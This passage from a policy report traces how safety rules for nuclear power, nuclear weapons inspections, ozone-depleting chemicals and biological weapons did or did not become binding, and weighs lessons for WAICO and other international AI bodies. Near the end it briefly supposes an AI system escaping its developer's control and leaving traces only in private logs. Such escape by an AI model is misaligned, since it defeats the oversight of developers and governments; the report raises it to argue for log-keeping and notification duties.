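Neither body threatened anyone, so other differences must explain why the Forum lasted and the Partnership was merged into the OECD. To close the Forum, the General Assembly would have had to let its mandate lapse and risk reopening the argument of 2005. The Partnership's members could merge it by agreement among themselves, and its secretariat was already in the OECD. The Forum also had thousands of regular participants and many local forums that wanted it to continue.

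The Forum also helped governments that opposed a new intergovernmental council, because they could cite it as proof that enhanced cooperation was already happening, as some members of the first working group did. This fits Shaffer and Pollack's warning that soft law can obstruct hard law. But it is weaker evidence for that warning than it seems, because the same governments would probably have blocked a council even without the Forum. Without it, companies and civil society would also have had less access to the debate.

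### Was either meant to harden?

The Internet Governance Forum's founding text contained no procedure for adding powers, and the only scheduled review of its work concerned whether it should continue. Those who wanted binding rules had hoped to get them through a separate process called "enhanced cooperation".

The answer for that phrase depends on whom one asks. Hendon wanted to signal "a real start to a process of change", and thought the demand for formal oversight could be set aside for the time being. The text had features that normally suggest an intention to go further, including a starting date, yearly reports and a call for global principles. These achieved little because the parties had never agreed what the process should produce. The pandemic negotiators are also late, but they know what their annex has to settle, whereas governments in the internet talks disagreed about whether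 there was anything left to negotiate. Those content with the existing arrangements saw the vague phrase as the whole settlement, while their opponents saw it as a first step.

The alternative to the Tunis compromise was arguably a failed summit. Supporters of the phrase "enhanced cooperation" gave up little that they could otherwise have won in 2005, and the phrase let them raise the subject again at every later review. The main drawback was delay, since two working groups met for years without being able to define their subject.

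Most of the evidence suggests that the Partnership's members did not intend it to make binding rules. Its founders may once have hoped that a scientific panel would lead governments towards common rules, but they gave up the panel to bring in the United States, which had insisted that the new body should not make policy. No later text contains a timetable for binding commitments. To adopt binding rules, the members would have needed either a new agreement, which the United States could have declined to join, or an OECD decision, which it could have blocked.

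WAICO resembles the Partnership in its work and the Forum in its broad aims, but its founding agreement differs from both of theirs. As Magliveras describes it, the agreement does not rule out oversight and lets the Council outvote a minority. The Forum's record is therefore weak evidence of whether WAICO will make binding rules. The Partnership's record is more relevant because the United States, its most powerful member, accepted a body that would not constrain American companies, and China may want WAICO to leave Chinese companies similarly unconstrained.

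## When have safety rules for a dangerous technology become binding?

Safety rules for dangerous technologies have become binding most fully where states could detect each other's breaches and governments lost something by staying out. The ozone agreements met both conditions, and their members went from a general duty to protect the ozone layer to numerical cuts in two and a half years. Inspections to stop the spread of nuclear weapons became compulsory for most states, but the rules on reactor accidents are still loose. States banned biological weapons in 1972 but have never agreed on a way to check one another's compliance.

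### Reactor safety as advice

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and 81 states approved the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956. Under the Statute, the agency's functions include setting safety standards. These standards apply to the agency's own operations and to projects that use material, equipment or information it has supplied. They apply to the rest of a country's nuclear industry only "at the request of a State".

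The Statute was specific about the agency's own projects. It gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they needed, and the agency could require a project to follow its health and safety measures. The Board of Governors had to report a breach to the UN Security Council, and if the state did not correct it, the Board could stop the assistance and ask for the material back. But governments mostly bought reactors and fuel directly from the United States and other suppliers, so these powers had little to apply to. In *Looking back*, Fischer lists four main tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency and finds that by 1957 there was little chance of achieving any of them soon.

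In the 1970s the world ordered 25 to 35 new reactors a year, many for countries that had never had one, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began writing common codes and guides for them. In 1974 its Board considered making these documents legally binding but decided to keep them as recommendations, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* by Fischer, an official who had helped negotiate the agency's Statute. Governments rejected binding rules again in the 1980s. In 1987, 47 governments described their nuclear regulators to the agency, and the regulators' purposes and functions generally matched the recommendations. Advice can evidently spread without being binding, although these governments were reporting on themselves, and on their regulators rather than their reactors.

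On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nobody was physically injured, and no significant radiation escaped. Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, recommended two treaties, one on prompt notification of accidents and one on mutual help. The Board turned both down because it thought clear guidelines would be enough.

Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, drafted the notification guidelines in May 1984, and the IAEA published them in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*. The main recommendation begins with "Neighbouring States may wish to consider".

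The IAEA had long wanted nuclear operators everywhere to report incidents so that others could learn from them, but it met resistance, apparently because the information was confidential and could show that a particular design was prone to accidents. The OECD's nuclear agency began a trial reporting system in 1980, and the IAEA opened it to any interested member state in 1983. By 1997, the database held 2,522 reports from 31 participating states, which each chose the events they reported.

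### Five months in 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Fischer notes that two days passed before the world knew. The Soviet government at first denied the accident was serious, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy*, and by the time it became more open, radioactivity had spread over much of Europe. Less than two years earlier, the Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines on warning neighbouring countries.

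The IAEA's Board decided on 21 May 1986 to have treaties drafted. The agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two texts by consensus. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October and the assistance convention in February 1987, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*.

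The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) is similar to the guidelines in content but uses much firmer verbs.

| | January 1985 guidelines | September 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|
| The duty | Neighbours "may wish to consider" making arrangements | A state "shall" notify "forthwith" |
| Who must hear of it | Neighbours that have made an arrangement | All states that the accident does or may physically affect, and the IAEA |
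| Threshold | A release that may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety | Almost the same |
| Contents of the warning | Facility, time, nature of the accident, release, weather, measurements, protective steps | Almost the same |
| Disputes | Nothing | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out |

The experts could finish in under four weeks partly because earlier experts had already settled the technical content. The accident gave governments the political will to accept binding rules, and they mainly had to change "may" to "shall". Without the earlier work, they would have had to agree on what counted as a reportable release while the public was still frightened.

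The duty to report an accident is still inexact, because it sets no deadline in hours and lets the country that has the accident judge whether the release could be significant for another state. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five declared nuclear powers of the time pledged to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The assistance convention is weaker still, since a state that receives a request for help must decide promptly and reply, but may refuse.

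Governments also had little to lose by accepting a duty to warn. A warning requires an official on call and a telephone but no change to any reactor's design, and every country whose neighbours have reactors benefits from the same duty.

### Rules for the reactors themselves

A treaty on how to build and run reactors took another eight years. The IAEA convened seven expert meetings between 1992 and 1994, according to U.S. Congress, and representatives of more than 80 countries completed the text in June 1994. The drafters left out any reference to the agency's codes because, according to Fischer, they feared that a treaty would fix in place standards that were likely to change many times.

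The preamble to the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994) calls the treaty an "incentive Convention" that commits parties to principles rather than detailed standards. The treaty's rules on institutions are fairly precise. Each party must have a licensing system, forbid operating a reactor without a licence, and keep its regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Most of the engineering duties are to take "appropriate steps". If a party cannot bring an old plant up to standard, it "should" carry out plans to close the plant, and the timing may take account of the country's energy supply and economy.

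Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety review one another's reports at meetings held at least every three years. Each party submits its report before the meeting, and the others may question it. Hans Blix, then director general of the IAEA, said in remarks quoted by the agency that these meetings would "verify implementation". NTI, a research group on nuclear security, describes the convention as having no verification provisions. NTI's description is fairer, because nobody inspects plants under the convention and a party that submits a poor report faces only comments from the other parties.

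The Fukushima accident of March 2011 was another chance to make the rules stricter. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring new power plants to be designed to prevent accidents and avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off the site. Under the amendment, the same objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants". Upgrading those plants would have been expensive. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*.

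The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reports that diplomats who sided with them said years of parliamentary ratification would delay the improvements, and a harsher treaty might deter countries already reluctant to submit to peer review. Others objected on grounds of national sovereignty, according to elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*. Cost also mattered, and American operators were under pressure from cheap natural gas. Lyman, a critic of the industry quoted by Swissinfo, said the industry feared that the cost of upgrades could push some operators "over the edge".

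The argument about ratification was serious. With 77 parties, an amendment needed 52 votes if consensus failed, and 58 ratifications to enter into force. It would have bound only the states that ratified it, so without the United States and Russia it would not have covered many of the old reactors. But the argument also suited governments that did not want the duty.

The parties chose to decide by consensus, and on 9 February 2015 they adopted a declaration in place of the amendment. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains both texts. In the declaration, the principles guide the parties "as appropriate", and owners of existing plants are to make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in a timely manner. The declaration also added to the peer review, because parties must discuss the principles at later review meetings. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, called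 the result a success in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But Bloomberg quotes him as saying that without the large nuclear countries the goal "wasn't achieved".

The European Union, which already had the power to make law, wrote binding rules after the Fukushima accident. Its July 2014 directive made regulators show how operators could upgrade old reactors. The accident led only to a declaration in international negotiations, where every large state could refuse binding rules.

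### How nuclear inspections became compulsory

The agency's inspections, which it calls safeguards, check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Statute gave them the same weak clause as the safety standards, applying them only to agency projects or on request, but they later went much further.

| Year | Step | What inspectors could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The Statute | Agency projects, and anything a state or its partners asked for |
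| 1961 | First safeguards system | Reactors below 100 megawatts of heat |
| 1963–64 | Extension | Reactors of any size |
| 1965–68 | Second system | Also plants that reprocess spent fuel (1966) or make fuel (1968) |
| 1971 | Model agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty | All declared nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons |
| 1997 | Model Additional Protocol | Undeclared sites too, with wider reporting and environmental samples |

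Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a small research reactor in Norway. The idea of foreign officials in their laboratories shocked many governments. Two changes, neither of them an accident, overcame this reluctance.

From the mid-1960s the United States used its position as a supplier to insist on IAEA inspections in new or amended agreements to sell nuclear plants and fuel, except those with the European atomic community. Fischer reports that every partner except Japan at first objected strenuously, but that all of them gave way because they still depended on American supplies. This was conditionality like the International Monetary Fund's, except that the supplier set the condition and the IAEA checked compliance.

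The Soviet Union also changed sides. It had long opposed the system, but in June 1963 it surprised the Board by voting to extend it to larger reactors. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, credited the thaw that followed the Cuban missile crisis. Fischer thinks the underlying reason was Soviet fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. By June 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, compared with 11 in force six years earlier.

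The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required every party without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all its peaceful nuclear material. States that had ratified the treaty by the time it entered into force, in March 1970, had 180 days to start negotiating an inspection agreement with the agency and 18 months after that to conclude it. A committee open to all the agency's members finished the model for these agreements by March 1971.

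In that committee, industrial states without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, won limits on routine inspections. Inspectors would go only to agreed "strategic points" and check material that the government had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The main response was the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to places that a state has not declared. It binds only states that accept it separately, and about 140 have done so.

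The system has obvious gaps. The five states that had nuclear weapons before 1967 are exempt from compulsory inspection, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, broke its agreement, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Still, no other regime for a dangerous technology has sent foreign inspectors into so many countries for so long.

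### Ozone: numbers that members could tighten

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1970s chemists worked out that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. States adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. It mainly required them to take "appropriate measures" against harm from activities that change the ozone layer. It did not require them to cut any chemical, because the negotiators could not agree on cuts. They asked instead for further talks aimed at a protocol in 1987.

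Two months after the Vienna Convention was signed in March 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. The ozone hole alarmed the public, but the negotiators in 1987 did not yet have proof that CFCs had caused it, so they acted on a forecast of ozone loss. The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 replaced the convention's "appropriate measures" with a schedule for five CFCs. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below from mid-1998.

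A cut of half was too small to stop CFCs from building up in the air. In the 1980s, the amount of one of the main CFCs in the air was growing by roughly 5 per cent a year, while roughly 1 per cent of it broke down each year. New emissions therefore equalled about 6 per cent of the stock each year. To stop the growth, they had to fall to about 1 per cent, a cut of five-sixths. Halving them to 3 per cent would have left the stock growing by about 2 per cent a year.

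The Montreal Protocol worked because its members could tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list. They do this through an "adjustment", which binds every party six months after notice, without ratification. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could adopt an adjustment, provided that it represented enough of the world's consumption of the chemicals (later, majorities of both rich and developing countries were required). Unlike with an aviation standard, a party that disagrees cannot opt out of an adjustment without leaving the protocol. In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of the original CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

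The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave non-members a reason to join. From 1990, members could not import the listed chemicals from non-members, and later restrictions covered exports and products containing the chemicals. Since member countries already accounted for most of the world's consumption, a country that stayed out lost most of its suppliers and customers.

Poorer countries had a fair complaint, because rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. China and India joined only after the parties created a fund in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol.

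It also helped that there were substitutes and that a powerful government wanted the rules. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its producers, led by DuPont, feared that American law would restrict them but not their European competitors. By 1986 DuPont had said that it could develop alternatives if the market demanded them. The American government pressed for deep cuts, which Britain and France were reluctant to accept. Its analysts expected the country to gain far more from avoided skin cancers than it would spend, even if no other country acted.

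Anyone with the right instruments can check whether the ban on CFCs is working. In 2018 scientists found, without inspecting factories, that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising when they should have been falling. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal factories, and emissions dropped again.

### Biological weapons: a ban without a check

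The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 began with a firm duty. Its parties undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban is complete, with no numerical limits. But the treaty provides no inspectors and no organisation to oversee it. A party that suspects another of a breach can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

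The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that hold the treaty's official copies, built a huge secret weapons programme soon after signing. In April 1979 a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

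Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried in stages to add a way of checking compliance. In 1986 they made a political commitment to exchange information each year on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many of them ignored it. After the Gulf War exposed the need for inspection in Iraq, they opened talks on a binding protocol in January 1995. By 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages that included compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories, investigations of suspected breaches and a permanent organisation to run them.

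On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that no further changes could save it. American officials argued that the proposed site visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defence research and companies' trade secrets. That December they also proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties had to suspend their review conference for a year. China, Russia, Iran and others had their own objections, so the draft might have failed anyway. In 2022 the parties set up another working group, whose subjects include verification.

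The American objection had some force. A few vials can seed a large batch, and the same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons and be cleaned quickly, so counting vials and equipment does not help much. But the refusal left governments with nothing better than suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that inspection can work for a related problem. It has an inspectorate in The Hague and restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and chemical companies helped design the checks. Chemical weapons are easier to find, though, because useful quantities weigh tonnes.

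### What accidents can do

| Field | Trigger | What others can detect | What a state loses by refusing | Strongest sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl | Radiation across a border | Little | Nearly all governments | Binding duty in five months |
| Reactor safety | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Only a large release | Little | European states | Principles and peer review |
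| Nuclear inspections | Fear of more nuclear-armed states, then Iraq | Material that inspectors can measure | Fuel and reactors | United States and Soviet Union | Compulsory for most states |
| Ozone | A forecast, then the ozone hole | Gases in the air | Trade, and money for poorer states | United States | Cuts, then a phase-out |
| Biological weapons | Soviet and Iraqi cheating | Very little | Little | None with enough weight | Ban without a check |

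Fischer found that governments kept the IAEA at a distance while nuclear energy was doing well, and gave it a larger role after things went wrong. The record supports this, but accidents have not always led to binding rules. Three Mile Island led only to guidelines, and Fukushima, which drove some 160,000 people from their homes, led only to a declaration. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak killed dozens but led to no new rules, because the government responsible could hide the cause for thirteen years.

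Chernobyl was different because other countries detected its fallout, so nobody could deny the harm for long. The remedy was also cheap. The accident prompted talks on reactor design too, but a firm duty there would have required governments to spend money at home, and the result was much less binding. Accidents seem to speed up rules that most governments already partly accept, but do less to change what governments are willing to pay for.

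Iraq provides a closer comparison, because the discoveries there led to attempts to strengthen the nuclear and biological regimes at once. The nuclear attempt succeeded in six years, with support from the United States and an atomic agency that already had inspectors, laboratories and a Board that could approve a model text. The biological attempt collapsed after ten years. The treaty had no staff of its own, and the United States opposed the protocol.

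### An atomic agency for AI?

Proposals to copy the IAEA for artificial intelligence became prominent in May 2023, when Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like it. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was open to the idea. Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, proposes a version for WAICO in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Huang wants a treaty body that harmonises safety standards and monitors compliance, with the IAEA's on-site inspections as the precedent. Because treaty bodies often become deadlocked, Huang would start with a framework convention and add protocols as consensus grows. The proposal also includes a civil society council and a facility for testing the most advanced models.

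People who invoke the International Atomic Energy Agency usually have in mind its inspections, which look for diverted nuclear material and do not establish whether a reactor is safe. The risk that an AI developer will lose control of its own system is closer to the problem of reactor safety, where the agency mostly gives advice and states review one another's reports. Inspections are a better model for a rule such as a ban on training certain AI systems, where the aim is to detect secret violations.

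Inspectors also need something to count. Nuclear material is rare, traceable and hard to make, but the accounts still never balance perfectly. In a 1967 trial at an American reprocessing plant, inspectors could not account for up to 0.3 per cent of the material. A large plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with about 1 per cent plutonium, separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The same error there would leave 24 kilograms in doubt, three times the amount that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Trained models are harder to count, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can easily copy them. The specialised chips that train large models are easier to track, but an inspector would also have to find out what they were computing.

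A sponsor would need something it could withhold, as the United States could with reactor fuel. The nearest equivalent is advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. But the United States has not joined WAICO, so the government that could make inspections a condition of supply is not a member of the body that might run them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempted the states with the most dangerous weapons from mandatory inspections. An AI treaty modeled on it would require inspections in every country except the United States and China, which have the strongest models. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the better precedent, because its strictest early duties fell on the largest producers.

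Another objection is that the agency's Statute gives it two jobs, spreading nuclear energy and guarding against misuse, whereas the safety convention requires governments to keep promotion and regulation separate. WAICO's agreement likewise gives it the jobs of widening access to AI and addressing the risks. Defenders can answer that combining the two jobs attracts members. Many states joined the atomic agency for isotopes and training and later accepted inspection, so states may need the promise of help before they will accept a duty.

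The strongest argument for the analogy is that a weak agency already existed when politics changed. It had tested its methods in Norway before the superpowers agreed on anything, and it could take on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had staff, procedures and a Board. On that view, WAICO or some other body is worth founding now even if it can do little. The difficulty is that few forecasts of AI progress leave time for a delay as long as the agency's. The Statute took less than three years from Eisenhower's speech, although Huang counts slow drafting among the agency's weaknesses. It then took another fifteen years to produce a model agreement that covered a whole country.

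The notification convention would be quicker to copy. It needed only three states to enter into force, and governments had drafted most of its content before they were willing to be bound by it. The UN Environment Programme proposed similar treaties for chemical accidents soon afterwards, according to Watanabe. An AI body could also draft rules in advance, starting now with the definitions needed for any duty to report incidents.

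Other countries may be unable to detect an AI accident as they detected Chernobyl. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the Chernobyl fallout on 28 April 1986, and the Soviet Union had to explain itself that evening. An AI system that escapes its developer's control may leave traces only in private records, such as the logs of the developer and of the companies whose computers it used. A duty to notify would therefore need to come with a duty to keep those logs and show them to someone outside the company.

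## How often do loosely founded organisations gain authority?

Most established regional organisations have gained some authority since their founding, but only about one in seven has gained a great deal. At any given time, roughly half of economic organisations are either defunct or making no progress on trade, their main task. The large comparative studies do not count binding safety duties. The ozone and nuclear agreements cannot be used to estimate how often such duties arise, because scholars chose to study them largely for their outcomes.

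### How common loose wording is

A random sample avoids this problem because it includes treaties that few people remember. Koremenos's Continent of International Law project has such a sample, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (2012), which draws on the project, finds that human rights agreements are less precise than the others. States also attach more reservations to them, which exempt a state from part of a treaty. About 32 per cent of the human rights agreements had reservations when they entered into force, compared with 13 per cent of those on security, 2 per cent on the environment and 1 per cent on economics.

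These figures describe treaties as first agreed, so they cannot show whether members later tightened the wording. But they suggest that looseness depends on the subject. Like a human rights duty, an AI safety duty would mostly restrict what a government does or permits at home, so a loose first agreement is unsurprising.

### What counts as open-ended

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, followed 76 organisations year by year from 1950 to 2010. They used a list of words to sort the founding documents into two types. The 44 "task-specific" organisations have fairly complete contracts about a particular problem, such as trade barriers or whaling. The other 32 are "general purpose" organisations with open-ended goals, such as the European Union's "ever closer union".

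Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering cooperation*, used a similar rule for 41 regional organisations from 1950 to 2019. They coded a contract as open-ended if it aims at broad but vaguely specified cooperation, such as a "community of peoples". They tested the rule by having independent coders apply it, and the scores agreed.

A charter can be open-ended without being vague. Lenz and colleagues distinguish how precise a charter's present commitments are from how open its future ones are. The founding treaty of an eastern Caribbean organisation, for example, has nearly thirty pages of detail on a common market but also aims at a closer union of the region's peoples.

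WAICO's agreement is nearly the reverse. Its duties on AI are vague, but it limits the organisation to civilian AI. The coders treated the European Space Agency's contract as closed-ended because its purpose is peaceful cooperation on space research and technology, and they would probably treat WAICO's the same way. A coder could disagree, since "addressing risks collectively" has no obvious end point.

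### How much authority they gained

Both studies measure an organisation's policy scope by checking which of 25 policies it works on. A policy counts only if there is evidence of that work, such as a budget line, a protocol or a new committee. Lenz and colleagues also score delegation from 0, where member governments control everything, to 1. The score depends on the powers of independent secretariats, parliaments and courts.

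| | Open-ended | Closed-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Policies added, 76 organisations to 2010 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Policies added, 41 regional organisations to 2019 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Rise in delegation, 41 regional organisations to 2019 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

In an earlier working paper of the same title, Marks, Lenz and colleagues (2014) had reached a similar conclusion about 35 regional organisations.

Loosely founded organisations can gain authority because new policies create work that governments cannot easily do themselves, such as preparing the agenda, collecting unbiased information and settling disputes. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and the North American Free Trade Agreement both date from the early 1990s. The North American institutions hardly changed in thirty years, while Mercosur, whose treaty is open-ended, changed its institutions eight times, adding dispute panels, a secretariat,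 a permanent tribunal and a parliament.

Public opposition can stop new policies from leading to more delegation. Lenz and colleagues found that this happened in organisations made up mainly of democracies once they faced about 30 protests a year. They found no such effect where most members were not democracies.

The growth is also slow. In the main model of Lenz and colleagues, an open-ended organisation adds about 0.136 more policies a year than a closed-ended one of the same age, or about one extra policy every seven years. Without protests, each additional policy is associated with a rise in delegation of about 0.014. Ten years under an open-ended charter would therefore add about 0.019 (1.36 × 0.014). That is about an eighth of 0.15, the rise roughly equivalent to creating a secretariat that alone sets the policy agenda and shares agenda-setting rights in two other areas. Even if WAICO's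 charter counted as open-ended, it would on this estimate add very little authority by the mid-2030s.

Besides delegating authority to an organisation, members can pool it by giving up their vetoes and accepting majority decisions. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, treat the two separately, since broad organisations tend to delegate more and narrow ones to pool more. WAICO looks like the narrow kind because it has a two-thirds vote and a secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. Hooghe and colleagues also argue that states give up vetoes when they expect many members, because unanimity then becomes hard to reach. WAICO's voting rule may therefore reflect how many members its founders hoped for more than any wish for a strong organisation.

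### Why shared identity matters

An open-ended promise is risky because members may later disagree about what it meant. Hooghe and colleagues argue that states take that risk with peoples they regard as part of a wider community. Shared norms make members more likely to read a loose text the same way, and they let a government make a concession without demanding an immediate return. Where members have little in common, they write a narrower contract.

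Hooghe and colleagues measure community by how far an organisation's members share a religion, culture, region, type of political regime and legal tradition. In their *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019), a rise of one standard deviation in community more than quadruples the odds of an open-ended contract. An organisation with a 20 per cent chance of having one would then have a chance of about 52 per cent. The United Nations is the main exception, because it has an open-ended contract although the model gives it a 13 per cent chance of one. The median open-ended organisation has ten members, while the median task-specific one has 110.

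WAICO's 38 founding members are spread over several continents and share neither a religion nor a legal tradition. But community does not always depend on geography. Hooghe and colleagues attribute the cohesion of the 55-member African Union to shared resistance to colonial rule. China's appeals to the Global South might give WAICO a similar bond, although Russia, Belarus and Serbia fit awkwardly in that group.

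It is hard to tell whether open-ended wording causes growth, because founders who already intend to cooperate more may prefer it. Lenz and colleagues addressed this with a statistical method that relies on whether the founders had once belonged to the same empire or federation. The method works only if that shared past affects growth through the contract alone, which is doubtful because it could also make every later negotiation easier. The 2019 appendix itself reports that community widens an organisation's work directly as well as through the contract. A new organisation therefore cannot expect to grow just by copying the European Union's wording.

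One member's dominance may also matter. Lenz and colleagues found in most of their models that regional organisations with more unequal members added fewer policies, but the 2019 analysis found no reliable effect. Hooghe and colleagues caution that their data cover only the order after 1945, which American power helped sustain. They also did not study how well organisations carry out their decisions.

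### Dead, idle and empty organisations

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them ended within their first decade. Members formally dissolved 58 and let 48 lapse through inactivity. Another 61 were replaced by a successor, and 40 merged into or joined another body, as the Global Partnership on AI later did. Nearly half of the 218 therefore passed on some of their work.

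Terminations rose during the world wars, decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. Global organisations survived better than regional ones, and technical or scientific ones better than economic ones. Organisations with many members also lasted longer, though this may be because successful organisations attract more members. WAICO is technical and open to all states, so it has a good chance of surviving.

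However, survival does not show that an organisation is effective. Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie* (2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as "zombies", which continued to operate without progress towards their goals. An organisation counted as dead in a given year if a standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive, and as a zombie if it still met but its members traded less with one another than their size, distance and shared language would predict.

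That test is rough. Any prediction based on averages will be too high for some groups of countries, so some organisations would count as zombies even if all of them worked equally well. The test also ignores success in other areas. For example, the Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper.

Gray attributes the differences mainly to staff. Organisations do better if they can attract capable officials and let them act independently, and worse if they compete with many similar bodies. WAICO's seat in Shanghai should help with recruitment, but there are many other AI bodies, and its secretariat appears to have little independence. In a more recent policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes that reformers compare an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. Once WAICO has a past record, this comparison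 would suit it better than a trade forecast.

Some organisations may be idle on purpose. Radoslav Dimitrov, a scholar of environmental politics, argued in 2020 that governments sometimes create "empty institutions" designed to achieve nothing. Such bodies hide failed negotiations and relieve the pressure for real policy. One of his examples is the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up after failing to agree on a forest treaty.

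Gray doubts that this is common, arguing that states would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for an organisation they expected to fail. This argument is good where the founders want the organisation's services, but weaker where they want an announcement, because a small secretariat is a cheap way to make one look serious. If WAICO provided training courses and shared models, it would not be empty in Dimitrov's sense, but it could still do nothing about safety.

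An active organisation whose members obey its rules may still have changed little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance can mean that treaties require only what states would have done anyway. If a treaty required every AI developer to publish one safety test for each new model, and developers in all the member states already published three, compliance would be perfect but the treaty would have achieved nothing. The better measure is how far members depart from what they would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues expected treaties that require larger departures to need stronger enforcement, because governments then have more to gain by cheating.

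### A base rate for a new organisation

The studies support rough estimates for several outcomes, though none of them is about AI.

| Outcome | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ends within 10 years | About 8% | 561 organisations founded 1815–2005 |
| Ends within 20 years | About 20% | The same |
| Dead or a zombie in a typical year | About 48% | 70 economic organisations |
| Delegation hardly changes | 10 of 41, or 24% | 41 regional organisations |
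| Delegation rises by more than 0.33 | 6 of 41, or 15% | The same |
| Members accept a binding safety duty | Unknown | None |

On these figures, a new organisation has roughly a 10 per cent chance of a large gain in authority over its lifetime. The 15 per cent in the table is probably too high, because Lenz and colleagues included only organisations with at least 30 permanent staff, a working structure and yearly meetings, and many weak organisations never meet these criteria. If only 52 per cent of new organisations stay active, as in Gray's sample, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. This figure is probably too low, because the regional sample already contains some idle organisations. A closed-ended charter lowers the estimate further. Most of the gains also took decades, while WAICO's members may need safety rules within a few years.

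Delegation scores do not reliably track safety duties. A new court for trade disputes would raise an organisation's score without making anything safer. The Montreal Protocol required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals but would barely have raised a score, because it gave little power to independent officials or judges. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents turned advice into a legal duty but would have added hardly anything to the atomic agency's score. The 10 per cent figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of a binding safety commitment. To estimate that chance, researchers would need to choose a set of vague charters without regard to their outcomes, then check at regular intervals whether members had accepted any precise safety duty that someone else could verify.

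## Can the other international AI bodies adopt binding safety rules?

Of the other international processes that deal with AI, only the Council of Europe's rests on a treaty that would oblige governments to control AI risks at home. By September 2026 that treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, had one of the five ratifications it needs to take effect. The United Nations, the network of national AI institutes, the AI summits and the talks between the United States and China produce reports, test methods and promises. The OECD, which absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, can bind its members but has issued its AI principles only as recommendations.

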